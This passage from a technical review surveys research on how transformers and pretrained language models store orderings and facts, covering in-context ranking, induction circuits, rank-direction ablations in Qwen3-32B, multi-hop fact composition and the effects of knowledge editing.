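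Networks can also store an order less well when the answer is available in the prompt. Russin and colleagues trained networks on neighbouring pairs from one order while letting them reason from the links in the prompt. In a second version, they disabled two attention heads that read those links. The networks with disabled heads later did better on untrained pairs when the prompt contained no useful facts. This is probably because a network that can copy answers from the prompt makes fewer errors, so training does less to make it store the order.

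### The choice of optimiser

Muon is an optimiser that developers now use to train large language models. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the patterns in the update have equal strength. This could affect geometric memory, which depends on training favouring a few leading patterns. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, stronger patterns appear earlier, and giving all patterns equal strength in each update should remove much of this difference in timing.

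*Muon Learns Facts Better* analyses facts in which a subject and a relation, such as France and capital, together determine an answer, Paris. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, ordinary gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the information that depends on the subject as the information that depends on the relation. An idealised version of Muon learned both in about the same time. But the model's embeddings are fixed and perpendicular, so they can't form a geometry, and the improvement is only in recall.

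*Muon Learns Facts Better* summarises work by Dragutinović and colleagues (2026) that is more relevant to structure. They found that, in deep linear networks and linear attention, a simplified Muon can remove the tendency to learn simple patterns first, and that this can impair the discovery of representations shared across tasks. No one has tested whether it also makes a lookup table more likely. In the tied model with nothing between its embeddings, Muon probably wouldn't change the final arrangement of the ring, because the circle is the best possible fit. It could matter more in a network with a middle layer, where a lookup table fits as well.

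In the same analysis, rotating all the embeddings together makes no difference to plain gradient descent or the idealised Muon. With an idealised Adam, it can change how far apart the two kinds of information are learned, and even reverse their order. The large path-star runs and Singh's ranking runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so a spectral theory based on plain gradient descent may describe them only approximately.

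### The conditions compared

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links in both directions | Needed for path-finding on large path-star graphs, but not for a geometry on small graphs | Strong for path-finding; weak for the geometry of large graphs |
| Self-links | Remove most zigzags | Moderate: one small graph, in line with theory |
| Identity statements | Reported to help two-hop reasoning | Weak as evidence about geometry |
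| Single links as well as paths | May allow a model to find new routes | Weak: a comparison between different studies |
| Small starting embeddings | Favour a geometry over a lookup table | Moderate: a controlled comparison on one small graph |
| Higher learning rate | Usually strengthens the geometry, but can be too high | Moderate: a few settings on small graphs |
| Weight decay | Can produce a geometry from large starting embeddings; not needed on the ring | Moderate for the ring; disputed for ranking transformers |
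| Dropout | May strengthen the geometry | Weak: the learning rate changed too |
| Weight tying | Prevents the usual lookup table if nothing lies between the embeddings | Strong for the simplest model; untested on large graphs |
| Pause tokens | Speed up path-finding | Moderate: several graphs, but no separate test of storage |
| Uneven frequencies | Favour stored orderings over reasoning from the prompt | Moderate: ten networks per setting, but the test favours common orderings |
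| Conflicting orderings | Harm storage more than separate orderings do | Moderate: ten networks, with a difference in cues |
| Less access to answers in the prompt | Improves accuracy on untrained pairs | Moderate: ten networks and a direct intervention |
| Muon | Evens out the speed of learning; effect on geometry unknown | Indirect |

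## Does it also happen when the facts are given in the prompt?

When the links of a path-star graph were in the prompt, transformers did no better than chance at choosing a path, although they could find paths through a much larger graph that they had memorised. Similarly, a transformer that has learned one fixed order can rank items it has never compared, but a network of the same design failed to do so when it had to read the order from the prompt.

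### A new order in every prompt

In its in-context condition, *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* gave the seven images a new order in every sequence. The prompt listed each neighbouring pair both ways round, followed by +1 or −1, and the training question always repeated one of these pairs. The network again had two attention layers, each with eight heads (attention operations that run side by side). Training ran for 40,000 iterations.

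After about 12,000 steps, the loss dropped suddenly and the network began to answer questions about neighbouring pairs correctly. But it stayed at chance on distant pairs from the interior of the order, such as B–D, though it did better on pairs that contained A or G. Adding the feed-forward layers of a standard transformer made no difference, and ten runs with different random seeds failed in the same way.

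The internal activity was also not arranged by signed distance, unlike that of the fixed-order network. The first principal component explained about 73% of the variance and separated neighbouring pairs whose answer was +1 from those whose answer was −1, but neither it nor the second component separated D–F from F–D.

### Matching and copying

The network seems to answer with an induction circuit, which finds an earlier match for the current input and copies whatever followed it. Suppose that the prompt contains the pair B–C followed by +1, and that the question is also B–C. The circuit then works in two steps:

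1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about B–C to the position of the +1 that follows it.
2. In the second layer, an induction head compares the question with the information at earlier positions. It finds the match at the +1 and copies +1 as the answer.

This always works in training, because the prompt contains every pair that the network has to answer. For B–D there is nothing to copy.

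To test this explanation, the researchers measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct earlier position minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. Every head's induction strength rose sharply when the loss dropped. They then ablated the heads one at a time by setting their outputs to zero. Only ablating head 4 did much damage, even though its induction strength was low.

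Other heads might have compensated for each removed head, so the researchers then removed all the second-layer heads except head 4 and one other. Accuracy depended strongly on the other head's induction strength. This suggests that several heads can do the matching, while head 4 passes on something they all need. The evidence for the circuit is good, but the ablations come from a single training run and leave the role of head 4 unclear.

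Partial matches could explain the success with end items, if the heads also attend weakly to any pair that shares one item with the question in the same position. For A–C, these pairs are A–B (+1), B–C (+1) and D–C (−1), which add up to +1, the right answer. For B–D, they are B–A (−1), B–C (+1), C–D (+1) and E–D (−1), which add up to 0. The sum would be 0 for all distant interior pairs, because the network would only be counting wins and losses.

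### Two kinds of training that restore the order

The same architecture can learn to rank items from the prompt if its training requires it. When the training questions included distant pairs, the network also learned to rank interior pairs, though more slowly than neighbouring pairs and pairs with an end item. Its accuracy did not rise with distance, so it showed no sign of comparing positions on a line.

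Pretraining on linear regression gave a result much closer to the fixed-order result. Each regression prompt contained 12 examples of an input x and an output y, where y was Wx plus a little noise. The weights W changed with every prompt, so the network had to infer them from the examples. After 50,000 iterations, the researchers gave the network ranking prompts without further training.

The network now showed transitive inference. Its accuracy rose with distance and was higher on pairs with an end item. It had no clear induction heads, and its attention was spread over many positions. The first principal component explained about 72% of the variance and arranged the pairs by signed distance.

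Regression supplies a scale because of how the ranking prompts represent a pair. The network receives the two images as one list of numbers, with the first image's numbers followed by the second's. The weights therefore also split into two parts, u for the first image and v for the second:

output = u · (first image) + v · (second image).

This is the additive form described earlier, which gives each item a single score. If the items have no features in common, the smallest weights that fit the labels give A to G the scores 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. For B–F, the output is 2 − (−2) = 4, although the prompt contains no comparison of B and F.

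The experiment shows that a network with two attention layers can use a scale it infers from the prompt. However, the researchers chose a pretraining task whose solution has this form, so the experiment doesn't show that networks tend to build an order from a prompt without such pretraining.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) had already found a similar split between learning from the prompt and learning stored in the weights. Each item had two features. Items AX and AW had one label, BW had another, and the test item was BX. A rule based on the first feature gives BX the same label as BW. Comparing BX with the examples gives a tie, because it shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

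Small transformers that learned the items in their weights always followed the rule. Those that read the items in the prompt chose the two labels equally often. When the items were in the prompt, a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with a billion parameters hardly did. When Chan and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on prompts that required a rule, it learned to follow rules in new prompts.

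This task has no chain of links, so it can't test for an order. But the tie for BX resembles the tie for B–D under partial matching, and the right pretraining task removed the tie in both experiments.

### Two strategies with opposite errors

A model could also rank items in the prompt by following the relations one at a time, which is the algebraic strategy described earlier. The geometric strategy compares stored ranks in a single step. Russin and colleagues derive how accuracy should change with the distance d between two items under each strategy.

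For the geometric strategy, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between the two ranks. The answer is right unless the noise reverses the sign of the difference, so

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

For the algebraic strategy, they use an order of nine items and never ask about the two at the ends. If the two items are neighbours, the model reads the answer directly. Otherwise it starts from one of them, picks a direction at random and walks along the order. It stops at the other item or at the end of the order, in which case the other item must lie on the opposite side. The model can take at most K steps, where K is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, and it guesses if it runs out. If L is the number of steps the walk needs, then

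P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K).

If two items are in positions 2 and 8, a walk from one towards the other needs six steps, which is always too many. A walk the other way reaches the end of the order in one step and always succeeds. The model therefore finishes half its walks and is right 75% of the time. The table gives the results of both formulas, with σ = 3 as in the illustrations of Russin and colleagues.

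| Distance | Geometric accuracy | Algebraic accuracy | Average steps in a full walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 80.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 95.2% | 77.5% | 3.25 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 75.0% | 3.5 |

More than half of the fall under the algebraic strategy comes between distances 1 and 2. A network that only matched and copied would also drop there, from 100% to 50%, and then stay at 50%. A straight line fitted to its results would slope down by about 7 percentage points per step, compared with about 4 for the algebraic strategy. So a downward slope alone can't show that a model is reasoning step by step.

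### Tests on networks, people and language models

Russin and colleagues first tested four-layer transformers they had trained to write out the relations along such a walk before answering. The networks' accuracy rose with distance on a fixed order learned in fine-tuning, but fell with distance on new items whose relations were given in the prompt. For these new items, more distant pairs also required more written steps.

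The second result is partly due to the training examples, which demonstrated the walk. It also depends on what the network writes. Three of the four kinds of written reasoning that Russin and colleagues tried gave the same pattern. In the fourth, the network wrote down the relation it had inferred so far between its starting item and the current one, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones.

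The human experiment doesn't have this problem. Forty participants learned which of seven objects some imaginary aliens preferred by answering 100 questions about neighbouring objects. They then answered questions about these objects without any useful clues, and about new objects with the full set of neighbouring relations on the screen. On average, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar objects and fell for the new ones.

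Response times support the idea of a walk more directly. For new objects, they increased from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, and they increased with distance in 39 of the 40 participants. For familiar objects, they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and did not depend significantly on distance. The two opposite slopes in accuracy appeared together in only 22 participants, so the average accuracy pattern is a poor guide to any one person's.

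Russin and colleagues also tested 22 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For stored facts, they asked about five real-world orders, such as countries by population. For new facts, they assigned heights to 11 people's names and listed the ten neighbouring relations in scrambled order. They excluded four models that did no better than chance on the stored facts. Fifteen of the remaining 18 showed the usual distance effect on stored facts and the reverse effect on new ones.

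The models gave each answer in a single forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers), without written reasoning. The reverse effect could therefore arise because models easily find a relation listed in the prompt but struggle with every other pair. Comparing only distances 2 to 6 would be a fairer test.

The written reasoning gives stronger evidence for the algebraic strategy. Longer distances required more reasoning tokens in 18 of the 19 models for which Russin and colleagues could estimate this. They also counted the inferences two models wrote in their reasoning. A question at distance d requires d − 1 inferences, each joining two relations that share an item. By 512 tokens, both models had written at least 90% of the required inferences at every distance.

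In one of these models, Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended most to the relevant relations during reasoning. Accuracy after reasoning fell, while direct answers about stored facts hardly changed. (Erasing the direction that encodes rank had the opposite effect.)

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If a prompt says that trucks are larger than windmills, a model that relies on stored ranks will contradict the prompt. Russin and colleagues used such conflicts to test whether models answer from the prompt or from stored ranks. They pretrained small transformers on data in which one order appeared in 20% of the sequences. When a prompt reversed that order and the transformers answered directly, their accuracy on distant pairs was below chance. They followed the prompt more often when they wrote out enough steps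 before answering, and distant pairs required more steps.

The language models showed a weaker version of this. Twenty-two models were each tested on five real-world orders, for 110 combinations. In 81 of these, direct answers were more accurate when the prompt matched the real order than when the prompt reversed it, even though the models were told to use only the comparisons in the prompt. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed orders increased as the models wrote more reasoning. In 89 of the 110, accuracy on reversed orders was at least 10 percentage points higher with 1,024 tokens of reasoning than with direct answers.

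Stored knowledge can also enter the reasoning. In one incorrect answer about a reversed order of US states, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct joined two chains of relations by adding that Texas has a larger population than Kansas, which is true in the real world but wasn't in the prompt.

People made similar errors. In a second experiment, participants read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and had to answer according to the statements. One group saw the animals in their real order, and the other saw shuffled orders. The shuffled group was 95% accurate on neighbouring pairs where the statements agreed with reality and 76% accurate where they conflicted. For pairs further apart in the order, accuracy was 83–87% and 56–61%. Stored knowledge therefore affected this group's answers even though they took much longer to respond, with a median of 10.3 seconds compared with 1.9 seconds for the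 other group.

Wording that suggests a scale may help language models in these cases. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* gave models orders of 20 items and allowed only yes-or-no answers, without reasoning. Some prompts asked the model to imagine the items on a number line, and others on a circle. The number line led to higher accuracy than the circle in all the models except the smallest, Gemma 1B. The difference was largest when the order in the prompt contradicted or scrambled the real one. (The main text mentions seven models including Gemma 1B, while the appendix lists nine others.)

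The paper suggests that the number line activates ordered representations the models acquired in pretraining. But the circle may be a confusing instruction, since items can't keep increasing all the way round a circle. The experiment also didn't examine the models' internal representations, so it can't show that they formed a line.

### Maps that form within a prompt

The map task provides the strongest evidence against a sharp division between the two kinds of learning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They averaged the model's internal activity for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the first two principal components. As the prompt grew longer, the words moved into the shape of the grid. When the prompt instead contained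 pairs of neighbours from a ring, the words formed a ring.

Park and colleagues measured this change with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of linked words. Apart from a constant factor, the graph Laplacian computes the same sum. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. Copying neighbours already in the prompt could not explain how accuracy rose.

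They also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual order of the week still occupied the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new links when the prompt was long enough, so it can represent a new arrangement from the prompt without replacing the stored one.

These results show that a prompt can reorganise a model's representations, but not that the model has inferred how distant words are related. Suppose the activity for each word includes some information about the word before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours. This is like one round of the averaging described earlier, which makes the large-scale shape more prominent. A plot could then show the grid even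 though information had moved only one step. The Dirichlet energy can't rule this out, because it depends mainly on neighbouring words.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use these maps. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They also measured how well distances between the representations matched distances on the map, a comparison that does include distant pairs. The match generally improved as the prompt got longer.

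The models reliably named a valid next word when they were continuing a walk in their own response, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new response. The maps were about equally good in both cases, so a poorer map doesn't explain the difference.

In a second test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The best score was about 40%, on the smaller grid. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt instead, some models scored above 75% on that grid. So the models could often learn the rule but had trouble using the map they had formed from the walk. Leading models that write out long chains of reasoning had some success with the task but were not reliable.

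Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task, so a map that is inert for one task could still be useful for another. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues found that changing the representations along the main components affected how well the model named valid neighbours. The model may use the maps to continue a walk but be unable to use them to answer other questions.

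### Is one forward pass too shallow?

A model can learn an order into its weights over thousands of updates. When the order is given in the prompt and the model answers directly, it has only one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers. If each layer can add only one relation to the result so far, a long enough chain will need more layers than the model has. Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token starts another pass that can use the earlier results. Russin and colleagues suggest the limit as one possible reason for the reverse distance effect in direct answers. The other possible reason is that a single-pass method may be hard to learn.

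The regression task shows how depth could matter. If each layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the items' scores, the order would spread inwards from the ends by one item per layer, as in the earlier calculation for training. After two layers, A and B would have positive scores, F and G would have negative scores, and C, D and E would still be tied at zero. A trained network may use a better method, and its accuracy on C–E would be a good test of whether it does.

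However, instead of adding relations one at a time, a model could join neighbouring relations into facts about items two apart, then join those into facts about items four apart, and so on. Three rounds would cover every distance up to eight. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so depth alone probably doesn't prevent it from ranking items six apart. The two-layer network trained on distant pairs also learned to rank seven items in a single pass.

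Learning such a method is probably harder. If training asks only about neighbouring pairs, the network can answer correctly by copying, so no error remains to push it towards another method. Even training on questions at every distance may not be enough. When Russin and colleagues varied the share of training examples that included written reasoning, networks given more of these examples took fewer steps to learn to handle new orders. Networks given very few learned less well, although their training questions also covered distances from one to six.

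## Do pretrained language models store facts this way, and what are the limits?

Most of the networks described so far learned a chain or graph that researchers designed. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, where digits, months, cities and people occur in many relations. Researchers have looked for ordered arrangements inside these models, and in one case removed an arrangement to see which answers depended on it.

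### Digits, months and sizes

Singh examined Qwen2.5-1.5B with three short lists: the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and adjectives of size from "tiny" to "gigantic". He gave the model each item on its own, recorded the model's internal activity at every layer, and correlated the items' positions along the leading principal components with their order in the list. The correlation was about 0.81 for the digits and 0.41 for the months, and it was similar in early and late layers. Singh first describes the digits as the most cleanly ordered list, but later puts the sizes ahead of them.

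With lists this short, chance alone can produce a noticeable correlation, especially since Singh looked for the best of three components. If ten or twelve items lay at random, the best of the three correlations would typically be about 0.4. The months are therefore no closer to a line than random points would be. The digits' correlation of 0.81, however, would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

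Singh attributes the low figure for the months to the calendar being a cycle, which can't fit on a line without a break. But a poor fit to a line doesn't show that the months form a circle. If they formed a perfect circle in the first two components, at least one component would correlate with calendar order at between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the circle's rotation, which is higher than Singh's 0.41. Fu and colleagues cite other evidence for circles, from earlier work that found periodic structure for months and days of the week in language models.

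Singh also fitted a probe to each list. The three probes used nearly perpendicular directions, so he concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order. But each item's representation has far more numbers than the list has items, so many different directions would fit a list equally well. Probes fitted to unrelated lists would probably be nearly perpendicular anyway.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used thousands of text samples instead. They studied how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent quantities such as the nesting depth of a bracket and the column of a table cell. For each value of a quantity, they averaged the model's activity over many tokens, then counted how many principal components they needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

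| Quantity | Components needed | Best probe score on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Code indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Size of a number, to the nearest lower power of ten | 4–5 | 54–69% of variance predicted |

Table columns are the clearest case of a single ordered line. Bracket depth also needs only one component, but in Gemma-2-2B the average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction. Depth 0 alone could therefore account for most of the variance. The size of a number, the quantity closest to stored knowledge, showed no clear order. The other quantities depend on a token's position in the prompt, so they are weak evidence of how a model stores facts.

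Groups with different averages can also overlap heavily. Fu and colleagues prove this for the last digit of a number. In every language model they examined, the embeddings of 0 to 999 contain a strong pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The pattern guarantees that the embeddings of numbers ending in 3 and those of numbers ending in 4 have different averages, but the individual embeddings can still be thoroughly mixed. The pattern was stronger in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, than in a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer and did no better than chance on the LSTM.

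To test whether their components matter, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activity along the three leading directions with the activity along those directions from a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell more than 28 times as much as it did with random directions. They acknowledge that this shows only that the probes depend on those directions, not that the model uses them.

### Removing the order from Qwen3-32B

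Russin and colleagues tested the model's answers instead of a probe's. They asked Qwen3-32B about the populations of countries, cities and US states. At every mention of a place, they recorded the model's activity in the token embeddings and after each of its 64 layers. They then found the direction most closely associated with rank by population. If a is a place's position along that direction, measured from the average, they could replace it with

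a′ = g × a.

Setting g to 1 leaves the model unchanged, setting it to 0 erases the order by giving every place the same position, and setting it to −1 reverses the order. The same change was made wherever a place appeared, including in the model's own reasoning.

They compared this with the experiment described earlier, in which they disabled 32 attention heads that read the prompt. (They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the information it carries without silencing it completely.)

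| Change to the model | Direct answers from stored knowledge | Answers after reasoning from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Less accurate | Unimpaired |
| Erase a random direction | Little change | Little change |
| Disable 32 heads that read the prompt | Little change | Less accurate |
| Disable 32 random heads | Little change | Little change |

For all three sets of places, erasing the rank direction made the model worse at saying which had more people, but it could still recognise the places and follow comparisons between them. These opposite effects are the most informative result, because general damage to the model should have hurt its reasoning too.

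The experiment was fairly small, with about 90 questions behind each result, so sampling error alone is about four or five percentage points. Russin and colleagues also used only one random set of heads as a control, because each new set required generating all the reasoning again. And they chose to disable 32 heads after finding that disabling 16 impaired reasoning only for US states.

Stronger changes to the rank direction had less effect in Qwen3-32B than in the small transformers that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch. Inverting the direction made the small networks systematically wrong, and writing a new random order along it moved their direct answers towards that order. In Qwen3-32B, inverting the direction did not push accuracy below chance, and a new order shifted the answers only slightly. The direction evidently contributes to Qwen3-32B's answers, but it doesn't control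 them the way it does in the small networks. The large model may also hold information about population elsewhere, which would conflict with the inverted order.

The direction that ranks places by population may also partly rank them by familiarity, since large countries and states tend to appear more often in text. If so, erasing it would also affect other judgements that depend on familiarity. One could test this with places whose fame doesn't match their population.

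### Where the order could have come from

None of these experiments shows that a pretrained model built an order from comparisons of neighbours. Training text contains many comparisons between items far apart in the order, such as "California has far more people than Wyoming". It also contains ranked lists and population figures, and a model that has learned each state's population can compare any two states without having seen them compared. The fine-tuning experiments with invented sports teams, described earlier, are better evidence because those teams could not have appeared in the pretraining text.

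Fu and colleagues trained transformers on altered versions of a text to find out which of its features produce a structure in the model. The last digit of a number became much harder for a probe to read when they moved the numbers from one text into another, which broke their connection with the surrounding words, or allowed at most two numbers in each training sequence. When they redrew every number at random and kept only the overall frequencies, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The usable structure therefore came from several signals. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment for rankings, for example by removing all the distant comparisons from a corpus and checking whether a model still learns the order.

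The models are also smaller and older than the strongest models of 2026. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and the largest model in which researchers have erased an order has 32 billion parameters.

### Several facts about one subject

A ranking gives each item one position, but a person has many attributes, such as a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. Ravfogel and colleagues study how a transformer could store such facts for N subjects and R relations. In their solution, each subject's embedding is a sum of codes for its attributes, one for each relation. The layers after the embedding contain no facts about particular subjects and only select the requested attribute.

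Suppose Ada comes from London, is a physicist and speaks English, and each attribute has a three-bit code. If each relation has its own block of coordinates, adding the codes puts them side by side. The word "occupation" then adds −1 to every coordinate outside the occupation block.

| | Birthplace | Occupation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's embedding | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Added by "occupation" | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
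| After negative numbers become 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only the code for "physicist" remains. A ReLU unit performs the last step by passing on positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. These units are in the multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. The same selection works for any subject, so the perceptron doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of subjects.

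A code of b zeros and ones can distinguish 2 to the power of b attributes, so N attributes need codes of length log₂ N. With R relations, the embedding needs about R log₂ N coordinates. For 4,096 subjects, each with 16 attributes drawn from 4,096 possibilities, that is 16 × 12 = 192 zeros and ones. Doubling the number of subjects and attributes adds only one to each code. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer can store the facts with an embedding of this order of size, though their proof uses codes several times longer. (The total storage still grows with every subject, because each one has its own embedding.)

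Their trained networks followed the prediction closely. With trainable embeddings, 128 numbers per embedding were enough to memorise every fact for up to 16 relations. With frozen random embeddings, 16 relations required 512 numbers. They then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768. The embedding size needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of N when the embeddings were trainable. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N if the perceptron had a fixed width, and with the square root of N if the perceptron widened along with the embeddings.

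The test with newly invented facts, described earlier, shows that the perceptron is a general selector. To write the new facts into the embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues first fitted a linear map for each relation that reads a subject's attribute from its embedding. They then solved for an embedding for each subject from which the maps would read the new attributes. The frozen network could often select the right attribute from these embeddings, as it had from the old ones.

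Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly readable attributes in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They trained probes to predict the output embedding of the correct answer from the model's activity at the last token of a subject's name. Their main measure was the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a correct answer in second place scores 0.5. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. In a separate check on Wikipedia facts that each model already knew, the probes ranked the correct answer first for 53–55% of the facts, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

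These probes are correlational, and names themselves contain clues, such as a surname that suggests a birthplace or language even to someone who has never heard of the person. For people, the probe already scored 0.44 on the input embeddings, which represent only the last token of a name. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 in later layers is therefore better evidence of stored facts than the 0.69 itself. It also suggests that pretrained models assemble a subject's attributes over several layers instead of keeping them all in the token embedding, which makes sense because most names consist of several tokens.

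### Questions that join two facts

A model that knows who wrote a book and who the author's mother is may still fail when asked for the mother of the book's author. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2023, and that later studies found the failures vary with the subject matter and the setting. Models often retrieve the bridge entity (here, the author) correctly, but their higher layers don't use it.

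*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an even simpler test, with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences each give one person's birth year. Three more each link a new person to one of the first three by saying they were born in the same year. The last sentence asks when one of the new people was born, so the model must follow one link and look up one year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

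Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, which is what a model would score by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model in the comparison reliably beat guessing, and changing the wording or the answer format made no real difference. The researchers trained these models for the comparison, so the result shows how little of this ability general pretraining produces at that scale, not what the strongest models can do. The prompt supplied the facts, so the result concerns only how models join them.

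Success on stored facts is hard to interpret for a different reason. A model can answer a question about the mother of a book's author without first identifying the author, if the book and the mother appeared together in its training text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite work in which successful models appear to work through an intermediate answer in some cases and go straight from question to answer in others. The title of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also ties the ability to combine facts to what was in the pretraining data. An average score on two-hop questions mixes these cases, so it can rise because a model combines facts more often or because more of the answers appeared in its training text.

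Transformers trained from scratch needed a second copy of the facts in their upper layers. Training on ordinary text may do little to create this copy, which may be one reason for the failures.

### What a single pass costs

The attribute codes answer one-hop questions with only one code per relation in each embedding, but longer questions would need many more. Suppose there are R = 10 relations and a question joins k = 3 of them, such as "Who is the employer of the teacher of Ada's mother?" With ten choices at each hop, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different three-hop questions about Ada. If the facts are random, the answers are unrelated, so Ada's embedding would have to hold 1,000 codes instead of ten to answer them the same way.

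Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways a model can answer such questions without written steps. It can store all Rᵏ answers in the subject's embedding, or use a very wide perceptron in each of k layers to look up single facts. The table gives rough sizes, without constant factors, for a million subjects, each of which needs a code of about 20 bits.

| Method for three-hop questions | Embedding size | Width of the perceptron | Layers |
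|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer in the subject's embedding | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| A lookup table in each layer | 26 | 10 million | 3 |
| Written intermediate steps | 200 | 200 | 1 |

With a chain of thought, the model first writes the name of Ada's mother. That name is now a token in the sequence, so its embedding supplies the mother's ten attributes, including her teacher. Writing the teacher's name supplies the teacher's attributes in the same way. Each step is a one-hop question, so no embedding has to hold more than ten codes, and the network barely has to grow to answer questions with more steps.

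Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that a model without written steps can't keep both its embeddings and its layers small. In this example, if an embedding holds fewer than about 166 bits, the layers must make up the difference for each of the million subjects. But real embeddings hold thousands of bits, and a second bound meant to cover that range has no effect here with fewer than two million subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the middle range is unresolved. Their two methods need a lot of capacity, but one that needs less may exist.

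Each wide lookup table stores every fact once, so the total storage grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of hops. A model with billions of parameters could have room for several copies. Learning to use them is a separate problem, because the amount of training data needed grew quickly with each hop in the experiments described earlier.

### Why path-star graphs escape the cost

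Given a leaf, transformers found the first node of its path up to eight links away, without writing the nodes in between. This is consistent with the requirements above because the path-star task has only one relation that matters, the step towards the root, and the model always answers the same kind of question. With R = 1, Rᵏ is 1 for any number of hops, so the model has to store one answer per leaf instead of a thousand.

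The answer is also the same for every node on a path. A 14-bit code is enough to identify one of 10,000 paths, and the links between neighbours pull the nodes of a path towards a common code. No such shared code exists in Ravfogel and colleagues' random facts, because knowing someone's mother reveals nothing about that person's employer or teacher.

Most real facts lie between these two cases. Siblings have the same mother, and people who work for one company often live in the same city. Ravfogel and colleagues describe random facts as the worst case and leave facts with such regularities to future work. A model should probably find multi-hop questions easier when many subjects share the answer. For example, the country of someone's employer should be easier to find than the mother of someone's employer.

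### What shared structure costs

When an embedding is too small for all its attributes, their codes overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks with 16 relations and only 24 to 48 numbers per embedding, then classified the mistakes. In 78–84% of them, the network gave another attribute of the same subject, such as Ada's birthplace instead of her occupation. Wrong answers chosen at random would match another of the subject's attributes only 0.37% of the time. With 48 numbers per embedding, the correct answer was still typically among the network's top three out of 4,096.

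Networks with frozen embeddings made different mistakes. At about 57% accuracy, 39% of their errors were of this kind, compared with 84% for networks with trainable embeddings. The pattern of errors could therefore help distinguish the two forms of storage in a model whose internals are hard to read. Some false statements by language models, such as naming the wrong capital city, resemble these errors, but nobody has tested whether overlapping codes cause them.

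Shared structure can also make facts harder to edit. In a lookup table, adding a link between A and E changes one entry. In the arc of five items, where neighbours are 30 degrees apart, one way to add it is to move E to the free place next to A.

| Score of E with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| After the edit | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The edit creates the new link but destroys the old one between D and E. It also changes E's relation to B and C. Nishi and colleagues call this kind of damage "representation shattering". They trained a transformer on an invented network of facts and found that editing one fact also distorted the representations of other entities, which impaired the model's recall and reasoning.

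The damage from an edit depends on how the facts share the space. Attribute codes in separate blocks are easier to edit, because changing Ada's occupation doesn't change the other blocks. An arrangement like the arc has no separate blocks, since an item's position determines its relation to every other item.

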